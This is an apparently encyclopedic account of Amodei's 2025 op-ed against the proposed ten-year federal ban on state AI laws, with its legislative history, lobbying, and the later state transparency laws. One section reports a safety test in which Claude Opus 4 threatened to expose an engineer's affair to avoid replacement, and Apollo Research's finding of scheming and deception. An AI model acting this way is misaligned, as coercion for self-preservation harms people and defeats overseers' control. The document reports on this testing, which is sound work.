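# Dario Amodei's 2025 New York Times op-ed against the federal ban on state AI laws

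## The proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws and how it would have worked

In May and June 2025, the United States Congress considered a ten-year halt to the enforcement of state laws on artificial intelligence. The proposal, which both supporters and opponents called the moratorium, was one section of President Trump's main tax and spending bill. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, opposed it in a New York Times op-ed on 5 June. Anthropic is a frontier developer, one of the few companies that build the most capable models, so the moratorium would have spared it some regulation.

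Federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. Congress normally preempts by replacing many state rules with one national rule. *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, published in the newsletter Obsolete, cites the uniform trucking rules of 1994 and the food-labelling standards of 1990 as examples.

There was hardly any national AI law to replace state laws. Fortune (2025) noted one exception that May, a bipartisan bill awaiting Trump's signature that would set stricter penalties for distributing intimate images, real or AI-generated, without consent. The left-leaning Center for American Progress, in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, attributes the states' activity to this gap. After watching Congress debate privacy for years without passing a law, state lawmakers concluded that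 waiting for Washington would mean no safeguards at all. Minnesota and Texas banned political deepfakes in the period before an election, and Utah required businesses to disclose when a customer was dealing with generative AI. By the time the House voted, states and localities had enacted or were considering about 1,000 AI bills, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*.

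### The House text

The ban began as section 43201 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *One Big Beautiful Bill Act*. The section opened with $500 million for the Commerce Department to modernise federal computer systems with commercial AI. It then would have barred states, cities and counties, for ten years from enactment, from enforcing any law or regulation "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had entered interstate commerce. States could still have passed such laws, but they could not have enforced them or the ones already on the books.

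The section was broad largely because of its definitions. It defined an "automated decision system" as any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI whose simplified output, such as a score or a recommendation, materially influences or replaces a human decision. That includes a lot of software that people wouldn't usually call AI. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, warned that the same definition in the Senate's version could block state oversight of insurance algorithms and utility rate models.

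The exceptions were narrower than they look at first. A state could go on enforcing a law that met three conditions:

1. Its primary purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI, or to streamline permits, procurement and the like in AI's favour.
2. It put no substantive requirement on AI (design, data handling, documentation, civil liability, tax) unless federal law imposed that requirement, or a general law imposed it equally on comparable systems without AI.
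3. Any fee or bond was reasonable, reflected actual costs, and fell equally on comparable systems.

Because "and" joins the three conditions, a state law would have had to meet all of them. Under a literal reading, an ordinary consumer-protection statute would have failed the first, since nobody wrote it to help AI, and a state would have had to argue that the statute did not regulate AI at all. A separate exception would have preserved any provision that carried a criminal penalty. The House added that exception and the reference to interstate commerce late, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The House then passed the whole bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214.

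The number of state laws the ban would have blocked depends on what counts as an AI law. The consumer group Public Citizen found over 200, while Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* put the number at nearly 100. A bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general said the protections at stake included enacted and proposed laws against AI-generated explicit material, deceptive deepfakes, rent-setting algorithms that discriminate, and automated phone scams.

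No federal rule would have replaced the state laws. *Obsolete* describes preemption without a federal replacement as something Congress "has never really done before". Supporters had a partial precedent in the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which stopped states from taxing internet access. But that law covered one well-defined activity, while the moratorium would have covered employment, housing, health care and elections.

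### From a flat ban to a condition on broadband money

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate. Republicans did not have 60, so they used budget reconciliation, which lets a budget bill pass by simple majority. A reconciliation bill must satisfy the Byrd rule, which bars provisions that do not affect the budget or whose budgetary effect is merely incidental to another policy aim. The Senate parliamentarian, a non-partisan official, advises on whether provisions comply.

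The House text was clearly vulnerable under this rule. A provision with no direct budget effect can survive if it is a necessary term or condition of a provision that has one. The Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation, said it "strains credulity" to call a decade of preemption a necessary condition of upgrading the Commerce Department's computers. It compared the House text to the 2021 attempt to raise the federal minimum wage through reconciliation. The Congressional Budget Office had projected that the increase would have substantial budget effects, but the parliamentarian advised that they were merely incidental.

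To make the ban a matter of spending, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, tied it to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which holds $42.45 billion for internet access in poorly served areas. On 5 June, the day Amodei's op-ed appeared, Cruz released a text that added $500 million to BEAD for AI infrastructure and denied BEAD money to any state that enforced AI laws.

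This first Senate draft was still a flat ban. *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025), by the advocacy group TCAI, reproduces the wording. One subsection withheld funds from states that did not comply. The next provided that "no eligible entity" could enforce AI laws for ten years, and every state is an eligible entity under BEAD whether or not it accepts more funding. The draft also dropped the House's exception for criminal penalties. The Center for American Progress points to the possible effect in Utah, which had recently extended its criminal law on child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images.

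After the parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, raised concerns, Cruz revised the text again. The Senate Commerce Committee's new version renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause" and applied it only to states that received BEAD money committed after the bill became law. It also reserved $25 million of the new funds for negotiating bulk contracts for AI infrastructure. MacDonough cleared this version over the weekend of 21–22 June, which surprised people on both sides. Vice President JD Vance and the Republican senator John Cornyn were among those who had expected her to rule against the ban.

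The Senate parliamentarian reopened the question within days, because the new wording seemed to put conditions on much more than $500 million. Senate Democrats announced her second ruling on 27 June. Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025) reported that the provision complied as long as its conditions applied only to the new money. Cruz declared the issue settled.

### What a state would have put at risk

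Cantwell worked through the example of Utah in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*. The Commerce Department had already committed $317 million of BEAD money to the state. Nobody had settled how to divide the new funds, but if the department had split them in the same proportions as the old, Utah would have received about $3.5 million of the $475 million left after the $25 million for contracts.

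Under the text that MacDonough first approved, Utah would have triggered the pause by accepting the $3.5 million. The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, pointed out that a single new dollar was enough. If Utah then enforced its disclosure law, the department could "deobligate" the state's grant, meaning withdraw money it had already committed. This power covered the full $317 million, so Utah would have risked roughly $90 for every dollar it gained.

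Cantwell went further and argued that refusing the new money would not have protected a state, because every state in BEAD would have had to certify in its regular reports that it was complying with the pause. The new conditions also seemed to cover passing BEAD money on to the companies that would lay the cables, which no state had yet done. Cruz's committee denied this, writing in its one-page summary, *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, that the conditions would bind a state "if - and only if" it chose to accept some of the $500 million.

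The legal analysis mostly favoured Cantwell. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, thought a court would most likely read the text as affecting all $42.45 billion. They also pointed out a less noticed problem, that the pause was worded as a prohibition, much like the federal law that stops states from regulating airlines. Courts have let private companies enforce that law, so an AI company sued by a state could have raised the pause as a defence, and a judge could have dismissed the case without the Commerce Department doing anything.

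The 27 June rewrite removed most of the risk for states that did not opt in. According to the Center for American Progress, in *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), it fixed nearly every problem the think tank had raised about the older funds, but one phrase still left some doubt. In Obsolete's reading, a state that opted in and took some of the $500 million would still put its share of the $42.5 billion at risk. Cruz and Cantwell were still arguing about it on 30 June.

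The offer would have put much more pressure on some states than on others. Montana and New York stood to receive similar amounts from BEAD, but Obsolete calculated that the money equalled 22% of Montana's state budget and 0.3% of New York's. These figures are rough and compare a one-time grant with a state budget, but the gap is so wide that Montana would almost certainly have found new broadband money harder to turn down. Once it had accepted, it could not have afforded to lose the rest. The law professor Gabe Weil added that in many states the governor alone could have taken the deal, binding successors for years.

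### The case for the ban, and the reply

The idea appears to go back to a May 2024 blog post by Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who proposed a "learning period moratorium" on state AI regulation. That December, a bipartisan House task force also floated preemption, but paired it with a strong federal standard. Its Republican co-chair, Jay Obernolte, told a conference in February 2025, "We can't preempt something with nothing." He later became one of the moratorium's main advocates in the House.

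Supporters of the moratorium mainly objected to what they called a patchwork of differing state laws that a company must obey all at once. An AI model is the same product in Ohio and in California, and a developer cannot easily build fifty versions of it. In practice the developer builds for the strictest state, so California's legislators end up making rules for people in other states who never voted for them. Cruz's committee objected to letting any one state "set AI rules for the entire country". A large company can pay lawyers to track every state's laws, but the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* quotes a start-up association that called compliance on a tiny budget "a complete barrier to entry". Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, also backed the moratorium.

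The argument for urgency rested on competition with China. Thierer and Kevin Frazier wrote in the legal publication Lawfare that the spread of state bills could hold back American AI just as that competition was intensifying, in a passage quoted in IAPP's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*. On this view, a pause would do little harm, because it would give Congress time to write one good national law without the country losing ground.

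Opponents of the ban replied that the state laws differ but seldom conflict. Obsolete publicly asked the ban's supporters to name two AI laws that a company could not obey at the same time. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian think tank, answered that state bills used 57 different definitions of AI, but he did not identify two contradictory requirements. California lets people demand that companies delete their data, but exempts data that another law requires a company to keep. A company can therefore also follow Colorado's law, which appears to conflict with California's because it requires companies to keep hiring data to prove they did not discriminate.

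The reply is correct but answers only part of the argument. Tracking fifty-seven definitions costs money even when none of them conflict, and the Center for American Progress concedes that small firms' complaints about this "may not be baseless". Its better point is that the patchwork arose after technology companies opposed federal privacy bills that would have given them a single standard. On China, Obsolete observes that Beijing already regulates AI more strictly than Washington does and has still narrowed the gap in capability. That is evidence against the idea that regulation itself loses the race, but China's rules are national, so they offer little evidence about the cost of complying with fifty sets of rules.

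The Byrd rule also weakened the supporters' case by making the pause voluntary. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised that the bill would end "the chaos of 50 different state laws", but a voluntary pause could do that only if every state signed up. California and New York, whose laws worried supporters most, had the least reason to sign up, so the likely result was a patchwork that still included the strictest states. The complaint about one state writing the nation's rules is an argument for a federal standard, and none of the drafts contained one. Amodei shared some of the worry about the patchwork, but his main objection was the lack of a federal standard.

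## Amodei's argument and the transparency rule he proposed instead

Amodei opened his op-ed with a stress test in which a person tells a chatbot that a newer model will soon replace it. The chatbot, which has access to his emails, threatens to expose his affair to his wife unless he drops the plan. According to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*, Amodei wrote that the scenario "isn't fiction" because Anthropic's latest model had shown a few weeks earlier that it was capable of this. He also warned that a Google model might soon help people carry out cyberattacks and that AI could help produce biological weapons, according to Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market*.

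Amodei argued from these cases that outsiders learn about such behaviour only if a company looks for it and publishes what it finds. Anthropic did this voluntarily, and he wanted the federal government to make it compulsory. Voluntary publication was patchy at the time. Fortune (2025) noted that Google and OpenAI had both drawn criticism for publishing safety reports on their latest models late or not at all.

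Amodei called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument". He believed AI could change the world fundamentally within two years, and that "in 10 years, all bets are off". A ten-year freeze, he argued, would prevent state legislators from responding during a period nobody could foresee. Because the bill contained no federal plan to replace state laws, he said the country would get "the worst of both worlds".

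The last step in the argument matters most, because even a reader who doubts the two-year forecast can ask why Congress should suspend the existing rules before writing others. The point about speed is less decisive, since a supporter of the ban could answer that laws written in 2025 would also become outdated. Amodei's proposal addresses this objection. A duty to publish test results can still apply when the tests change, while a detailed technical requirement may not.

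Amodei called the motives for the moratorium understandable and said he was sympathetic to worries about a patchwork of state laws and about competition with China. He also praised the Trump administration for restricting AI chip exports to China and for making it easier to build AI infrastructure in the United States.

### The blackmail test

The test comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4, the report on safety testing that Anthropic published with the model in May 2025. Anthropic asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails implying that the company would soon replace it with a new AI system, and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

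The model often threatened to reveal the affair. It tried blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails said that the new system shared the model's values and was more capable, and more often when they implied that the new system did not share those values. Earlier Claude models also tried blackmail, but less often.

Anthropic had built the scenario so that the model could only blackmail or accept its replacement. The company reported that when it had other options, the model strongly preferred to plead its case ethically, such as by emailing the people in charge. Anthropic also found the blackmail hard to elicit and easy to spot, and did not think its findings on the model's behaviour amounted to a major new risk.

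Matthew Mittelsteadt, a technology fellow at the libertarian Cato Institute, told Reason that the test was "very contrived" and that nobody needs an AI system's permission to turn it off. Anthropic's own account supports the first point, but Amodei had claimed only that the model was capable of blackmail, which the test does show. The second point seems weaker, because blackmail can influence the person who decides whether to turn the system off.

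The case for compulsory disclosure also doesn't depend on how realistic this scenario was. The same system card reports that Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, examined an early version of the model and advised against deploying it because the model schemed and deceived so readily. Anthropic blamed this largely on a fault that it later mostly fixed, though the company had not repeated Apollo's tests on the final model. A company could have chosen to keep such advice private.

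Mittelsteadt agreed with much of Amodei's proposal, calling national transparency regulation "absolutely the way to go". He objected to having fifty state versions of it, which he thought could make models harder to understand. He also pointed out that no American law would stop a hostile developer abroad, though this counts equally against any domestic safety rule.

### A federal rule that could replace state laws

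Amodei asked the White House and Congress to work on a transparency standard instead of the moratorium. The standard would cover companies building the most capable models, according to another news report, *In 10 years, all bets are off*. Each company would have to adopt a policy for testing its models and publish it on its website, along with its plans for addressing the risks. It would also have to disclose what it had done in light of the test results to make sure a model was safe.

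Amodei's proposed rule would have required AI developers to make disclosures to the public and Congress, but not to meet a minimum standard. Lawmakers could use the disclosures to decide whether to do more. Amodei later explained that this evidence could help legislators target the most concerning risks once those risks were clearer. By 2026 he thought they were clear enough and was calling for binding rules.

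In the op-ed, Amodei also said he wanted state laws to focus narrowly on transparency, without being "overly prescriptive or burdensome". If Congress then adopted a national transparency standard, it could supersede those laws. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes his "worst of both worlds" passage but omits his position on state laws.

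Amodei accepted preemption, provided that Congress wrote the federal rule first. Representative Obernolte had said something similar in February, before he took up the moratorium. The op-ed was therefore not a defence of state regulation in general. The Hill's summary suggests that the national standard would have displaced only state transparency laws and left state rules on deepfakes or hiring in place, though its scope would have depended heavily on how Congress drafted it.

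Critics attacked this part of the plan from opposite directions. Neil Chilson, who had also made the patchwork argument against *Obsolete*, thought Amodei was describing state laws that hardly existed. In a post that Reason quotes, he wrote that the leading state proposals included audits, algorithmic assessments and consumer disclosures, and that some carried criminal penalties. He saw the real choice as one between these proposals and a "transparency-only federal floor". He must have meant a ceiling, since a floor would have let the states keep all of these measures.

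Chilson was right that defeating the moratorium would preserve every state law, including the kinds that Amodei disliked. Amodei couldn't make legislatures write the narrow laws he recommended. But the evidence from 2025 favours Amodei on the laws aimed at developers. In September, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, found that most states had regulated particular uses of AI in areas they traditionally govern. A few were debating rules for developers, and those bills largely concerned transparency. Chilson's list fit state AI bills as a whole much better than the bills on frontier developers, at least until Illinois added audits in 2026.

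The other criticism came from the AI Now Institute, a research group that wants much tougher regulation of the industry. In *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) welcomed Amodei's opposition to the ban and agreed that transparency should be compulsory. But they were alarmed by the prospect of a federal law that required basic disclosures and stopped the states from going further. They thought this could be as harmful as having no regulation, because it would give the industry legitimacy while letting it carry on as before.

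Brennan and colleagues cited facial recognition as a precedent. In 2019, as calls grew for bans on its use in areas such as policing, several technology companies began to say they supported regulation. Washington state then passed a law, backed by Microsoft, that made audits optional, although many campaigners had wanted to ban police use altogether. For AI, Brennan and colleagues asked for outright bans on the worst uses, testing before release, limits on the use of personal data and stronger antitrust enforcement.

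Amodei's best reply is that disclosure comes first and gives lawmakers the evidence for stricter rules later. This works if Congress acts on that evidence, but its record on privacy gives little reason to expect it to. If federal law barred states from setting stricter rules and Congress stalled, nobody could tighten the rules. A federal minimum that states could exceed would avoid this problem but do little for companies that want a single set of rules. Amodei leaves the choice between the two open, writing only that a national standard "could" supersede state laws.

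### Anthropic's July 2025 framework

On 7 July, six days after the Senate removed the moratorium, Anthropic published a more detailed version of the idea. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) offered it for use at the state, federal or international level. A large developer would have to do three things:

1. Write a "secure development framework" that explains how it will assess and reduce unreasonable risks. These must include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, and harms from models that act autonomously in ways their developers did not intend.
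2. Publish the framework on its website and certify that it is complying.
3. Publish a system card when it deploys a model, summarising the tests, the results and the safeguards, and update the card after any substantial revision.

Companies could black out sensitive details. Lying about compliance would be illegal, so that existing whistleblower protections would cover employees who exposed it. The government would not set technical standards, because Anthropic thinks evaluation methods go out of date within months.

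The proposal did not require companies to report accidents or undergo outside audits. Regulators would have relied on each company's description of itself, checked mainly by employees willing to speak up. Companies would also have had a legal incentive to write vague frameworks, because the law would hold them to their own promises. Publication would have reduced this incentive somewhat, because anyone could compare a vague framework with a rival's. Anthropic also wanted to stop companies from withdrawing what they had already published. It said Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had frameworks similar to its own.

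Reason magazine's main objection to the op-ed was that people should distrust the head of an established company who asks for regulation, because new rules tend to keep competitors out and protect profits. But Anthropic suggested covering only the largest developers, with example cutoffs of around $100 million in annual revenue or around $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. A start-up below those levels would be exempt, so the rule could hardly keep it out of the market.

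The state laws set an even higher revenue threshold, $500 million. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) concludes that neither the California law nor the New York one applies to small developers. This is nearly right, although a smaller company that trained a model above the computing threshold would still owe some basic disclosures and incident reports. Very few small companies could afford to train one. Reason's suspicion is still partly plausible for large rivals, because a rule modelled on what Anthropic already does requires very little change from Anthropic and more from a competitor that publishes late or not at all.

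### Three state laws

California enacted much of this in SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic endorsed it but still preferred a federal framework. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and its final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments were meant to align the act more closely with California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026.

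All three laws use nearly the same definitions. *California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in the legal archive AGORA, defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained or begun training such a model and that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The central term, "catastrophic risk", means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

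A large developer in California must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces these risks, including those from models it uses only internally. It must review the framework every year and justify any material change within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must summarise its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The law also penalises a company that breaks its own framework, whereas Anthropic's July proposal focused on companies that lie about their compliance.

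SB 53 goes beyond that proposal by also requiring incident reports. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, so the public will see only an annual summary without names.

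The blackmail test would not have counted as an incident under the law, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls but excludes behaviour in a test designed to elicit it. It is less clear whether a company would have to publish such a result in its report on a new model, because the summaries in that report concern catastrophic risk, and exposing one engineer's affair would cause far less than $1 billion in damage. Disclosure of the case that opened Amodei's op-ed might therefore still be voluntary.

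The details for New York and Illinois come from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. For one large developer, the main duties compare as follows:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
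| Published framework | Yes | Yes | From 1 January 2028 |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Filing with the state | No general registration | Disclosure statement every two years, plus a share of the state's costs | Disclosure statement every year, plus a share of the state's costs |
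| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York's 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. The state is setting up an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. The office may write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so developers' duties could grow without a new statute.

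The audit is the biggest difference, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out. In mid-2025, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed a draft of SB 53 that required annual audits from 2030. The start date was meant to give the young auditing industry time to grow, but the final law does not require audits. In Illinois, the auditor and the company cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets access to the unredacted documents and reports on whether the company has substantially complied. The company must then publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

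The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* objects that, without an agreed way to evaluate AI systems, such audits could be inconsistent or even meaningless. That would be a serious problem if auditors had to certify that a model was safe. But the Illinois law requires them only to check whether the company met its legal duties and followed its published framework. They can do that without agreeing on how to measure danger, although an audit against a vague framework will again be easy to pass.

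For frontier developers, the feared patchwork has so far consisted of three versions of much the same law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard. This weakens the complaint about conflicting rules, but it also means three legislatures are in effect setting national policy, which supporters of the moratorium objected to from the start. Even Daniel Didech, the lead sponsor of SB 315 in the Illinois House, said that "the states shouldn't be doing this" and that a federal approach would be best.

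The three state laws already allow for a federal standard in limited ways. California and New York can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting in place of their own, though New York would still want copies of the reports. Illinois would let a federal law replace its whole act, but only if that law also required equivalent outside audits. The standard Amodei proposed in June 2025 did not require audits, so it would not have qualified, and Congress would have had to override the Illinois act.

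## Where the AI companies stood and how the Senate came to vote 99–1

Amodei broke with most of his industry when he publicly opposed the moratorium. Several large AI companies and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had already asked the federal government to override state AI laws, although most had asked for something narrower than what the House passed.

They made these requests to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which in February 2025 invited comments by 15 March on a planned AI Action Plan, according to Just Security's *US AI Action Plan*. Obsolete compared the submissions and traced what lobbyists and trade groups did for the companies. Most of the companies belonged to TechNet, a trade association that suggested a moratorium of its own.

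| | Request to the White House | Lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preemption, with a voluntary federal framework | Belonged to TechNet |
| Meta | Preemption of state laws that conflict with the administration's agenda | Belonged to TechNet; had a lobbyist pushing for the ban; funded a group that advertised for it |
| Google | Preemption, with a national framework for frontier models | Belonged to TechNet; had a lobbyist pushing for the ban |
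| Amazon | Complained of a "growing patchwork" without asking outright for preemption | Belonged to TechNet; had a lobbyist pushing for the ban |
| Microsoft | Did not mention preemption | Had a lobbyist pushing for the ban |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Preemption of state restrictions on model development | Pushed for preemption directly |
| Anthropic | Did not mention preemption | Belonged to TechNet; lobbied Congress against the ban |

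In its submission, OpenAI (2025) put preemption first among its proposals. Companies would volunteer to work with the Commerce Department on testing and national security risks, and in return they would get relief from the 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year. The preemption it specified was narrower and covered only state rules on "frontier model security". OpenAI's example was SB 1047, a California bill that would have required the largest developers to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. OpenAI argued that such laws help China because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones.

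Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Cruz at a Senate hearing in May that he found it hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation". In June he told the podcast Hard Fork that a patchwork "would probably be a real mess". He still thought some regulation was necessary but doubted that lawmakers could keep up with the technology. Amodei also cited the speed of change but reached the opposite conclusion about state laws. Altman did not endorse the ten-year ban in either remark, though OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, posted in support of preemption as the Senate vote approached.

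An anonymous political consultant who advised the ban's opponents told the newsletter Obsolete that Meta and Andreessen Horowitz pushed hardest for the ban. An unnamed technology lobbyist told Obsolete that the ban was a "fluke" that came from Andreessen Horowitz, and that the bigger companies all wanted it but feared that asking for it would look greedy. Opponents of the ban had a reason to tell the story this way, but Meta's spending is consistent with it. American Edge, a lobbying group that Meta had given tens of millions of dollars, said it was buying at least $1 million of advertising in support of the ban.

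Microsoft's position is less clear than the other companies', but it probably wanted the ban and preferred to let others ask for it. It had not formally opposed SB 1047, it stayed out of TechNet, and the consultant called its lobbying "pretty tame". But the Financial Times reported that a lobbyist acting for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta was pushing for the moratorium, and Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) called the measure a top priority for Microsoft and Meta.

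### Anthropic's lobbying

Anthropic's record was less clear-cut than the op-ed suggests. Its ten-page March submission asked for stronger government testing of models, tighter export controls, better security at AI companies and 50 gigawatts of new power, according to the summary in *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy*. It did not address state laws. Meanwhile TechNet, of which Anthropic was a paying member, suggested a moratorium on state laws about frontier model development "until national standards are adopted".

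Belonging to a trade group doesn't prove agreement with everything it proposes. TechNet's version was much milder than the House's, since it would have left state laws on deepfakes and hiring in place and ended once Congress acted. But it would have suspended state transparency rules for frontier developers before any federal rule existed, the sequence Amodei objected to in June.

In *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*, Albergotti (2025) reported for the news site Semafor that by late May Anthropic was urging members of Congress to vote against the ban. This angered White House staff who worked on AI policy. At one meeting, officials complained that Anthropic had hired several people from the Biden administration, including Elizabeth Kelly and Tarun Chhabra. They also resented that an Anthropic adviser had opposed a deal to send American AI technology to Gulf states, and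 that Amodei had recently predicted AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

The op-ed came six days after this report, so the White House already knew Anthropic's position. That may be partly why Amodei took care to praise parts of Trump's AI policy in the op-ed.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk and lobbied against the ban, lists Anthropic as an opponent of preemption and OpenAI, Google and Meta as supporters. The list is right about the 2025 bill but omits that Amodei would have let a federal transparency standard override state ones. The institute found no public position on preemption from Elon Musk's company xAI, although Musk had supported SB 1047.

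### The Republican objections

Republicans held 53 of the Senate's 100 seats. Removing the moratorium from the bill required an amendment, and an amendment fails on a tie, as one on school scholarships did earlier the same night, 50–50. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted to remove it, they would still need four Republicans.

The revolt first became visible in the House, where Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia announced on 3 June that she had voted for the bill without knowing it contained the moratorium, and that she would vote against it if it came back with the ban intact. The House had passed the bill by a single vote, so her threat was serious. Jason Van Beek, who led the Future of Life Institute's lobbying, warned that she would face "unbelievable pressure" if she alone stood in the way of the president's main bill.

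In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wrote to the Republican leader, John Thune, asking him to remove the moratorium, and Josh Hawley of Missouri and Rand Paul of Kentucky reportedly signed her letter. Ron Johnson of Wisconsin also rebelled, according to Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, and two more Republicans, Kevin Cramer and Rick Scott, expressed concerns. Some objectors disliked giving large technology companies special treatment, while others cared mainly about states' rights.

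State politicians had a more direct interest, because the ban would have stopped them from enforcing their states' AI laws. Arkansas's governor, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, Trump's former press secretary, wrote to congressional leaders with 16 other Republican governors. They supported the bill and Trump's AI policy, but not a provision that took away "states' powers to protect our citizens". MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill* reports that more than 260 state legislators also wrote to Congress. The 40 attorneys general had already objected. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf that her legislature had just passed AI measures to protect children and would not meet again for two years, so it could not have responded if the ban had blocked them.

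Outside groups added to the pressure. The Markup lists the Teamsters union, the civil rights group NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals among the opponents, a mix that gave senators of both parties constituents to worry about. Bereaved parents also wrote against the ban, including Megan Garcia, who is suing a chatbot company over her 14-year-old son's suicide. Trump's technology advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported the ban.

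### The Blackburn–Cruz compromise

On Sunday 29 June, Cruz and Blackburn announced a deal that shortened the pause from ten years to five and kept the link to the new broadband money (Congressional Record, 2025). It also protected "generally applicable" laws, with examples that mattered to Blackburn: child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and a person's rights over their name, image, voice or likeness. The country music industry most wanted to keep Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which stops AI tools from copying an artist's voice without consent.

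This improved on the House text in one respect, because an ordinary consumer-protection law no longer had to have the primary purpose of helping AI for a state to enforce it.

But the protection covered only general laws, and many of the laws Blackburn wanted to save deal specifically with AI. Even a general law qualified only if it affected AI systems "without undue or disproportionate burden", and the text did not define those words. A rule against cloning singers' voices falls mainly on voice-cloning tools, so a company could have argued that the burden was disproportionate. The Institute for Law and AI concluded that the amendment seemingly failed to protect the laws it was meant to exempt, and that the burden test would lead to a lot of litigation.

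Cantwell called the deal "Section 230 on steroids", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*. Section 230 is the federal law that shields websites from most liability for what their users post.

Blackburn had another reason to agree. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* cites Politico's reporting that she thought a deal would make Cruz more likely to advance her Kids Online Safety Act. The institute's analysis appeared that same Sunday night, and on Monday advocacy groups circulated it to Senate leaders.

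Two prominent Trump supporters began their own campaign on Monday morning, which Nguyen reconstructed from interviews for The Verge in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*. Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer, called Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, at 8 a.m. and asked for an hour on Bannon's programme War Room to attack the compromise, which Davis considered worse than the original. Davis says that 3,000 listeners contacted their senators 9,000 times that day. Bannon spoke to Blackburn and promised her his audience's support if she backed out of the compromise.

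At about 6 p.m. Bannon announced on air that Blackburn had done so. She confirmed it two hours later, saying that the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She then filed an amendment with Cantwell to remove the whole section.

Bannon's role in this is disputed. Blackburn's office denies that he persuaded her, but Van Beek, who had no obvious reason to flatter him, told Nguyen that events "basically" went as Bannon and Davis described. Transformer gives much of the credit to the Institute for Law and AI, Encode, and Americans for Responsible Innovation. These accounts are compatible, since the legal analysis gave Blackburn a reason to abandon the deal and the calls from Trump's supporters made it safer for her to do so.

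### The vote on 1 July

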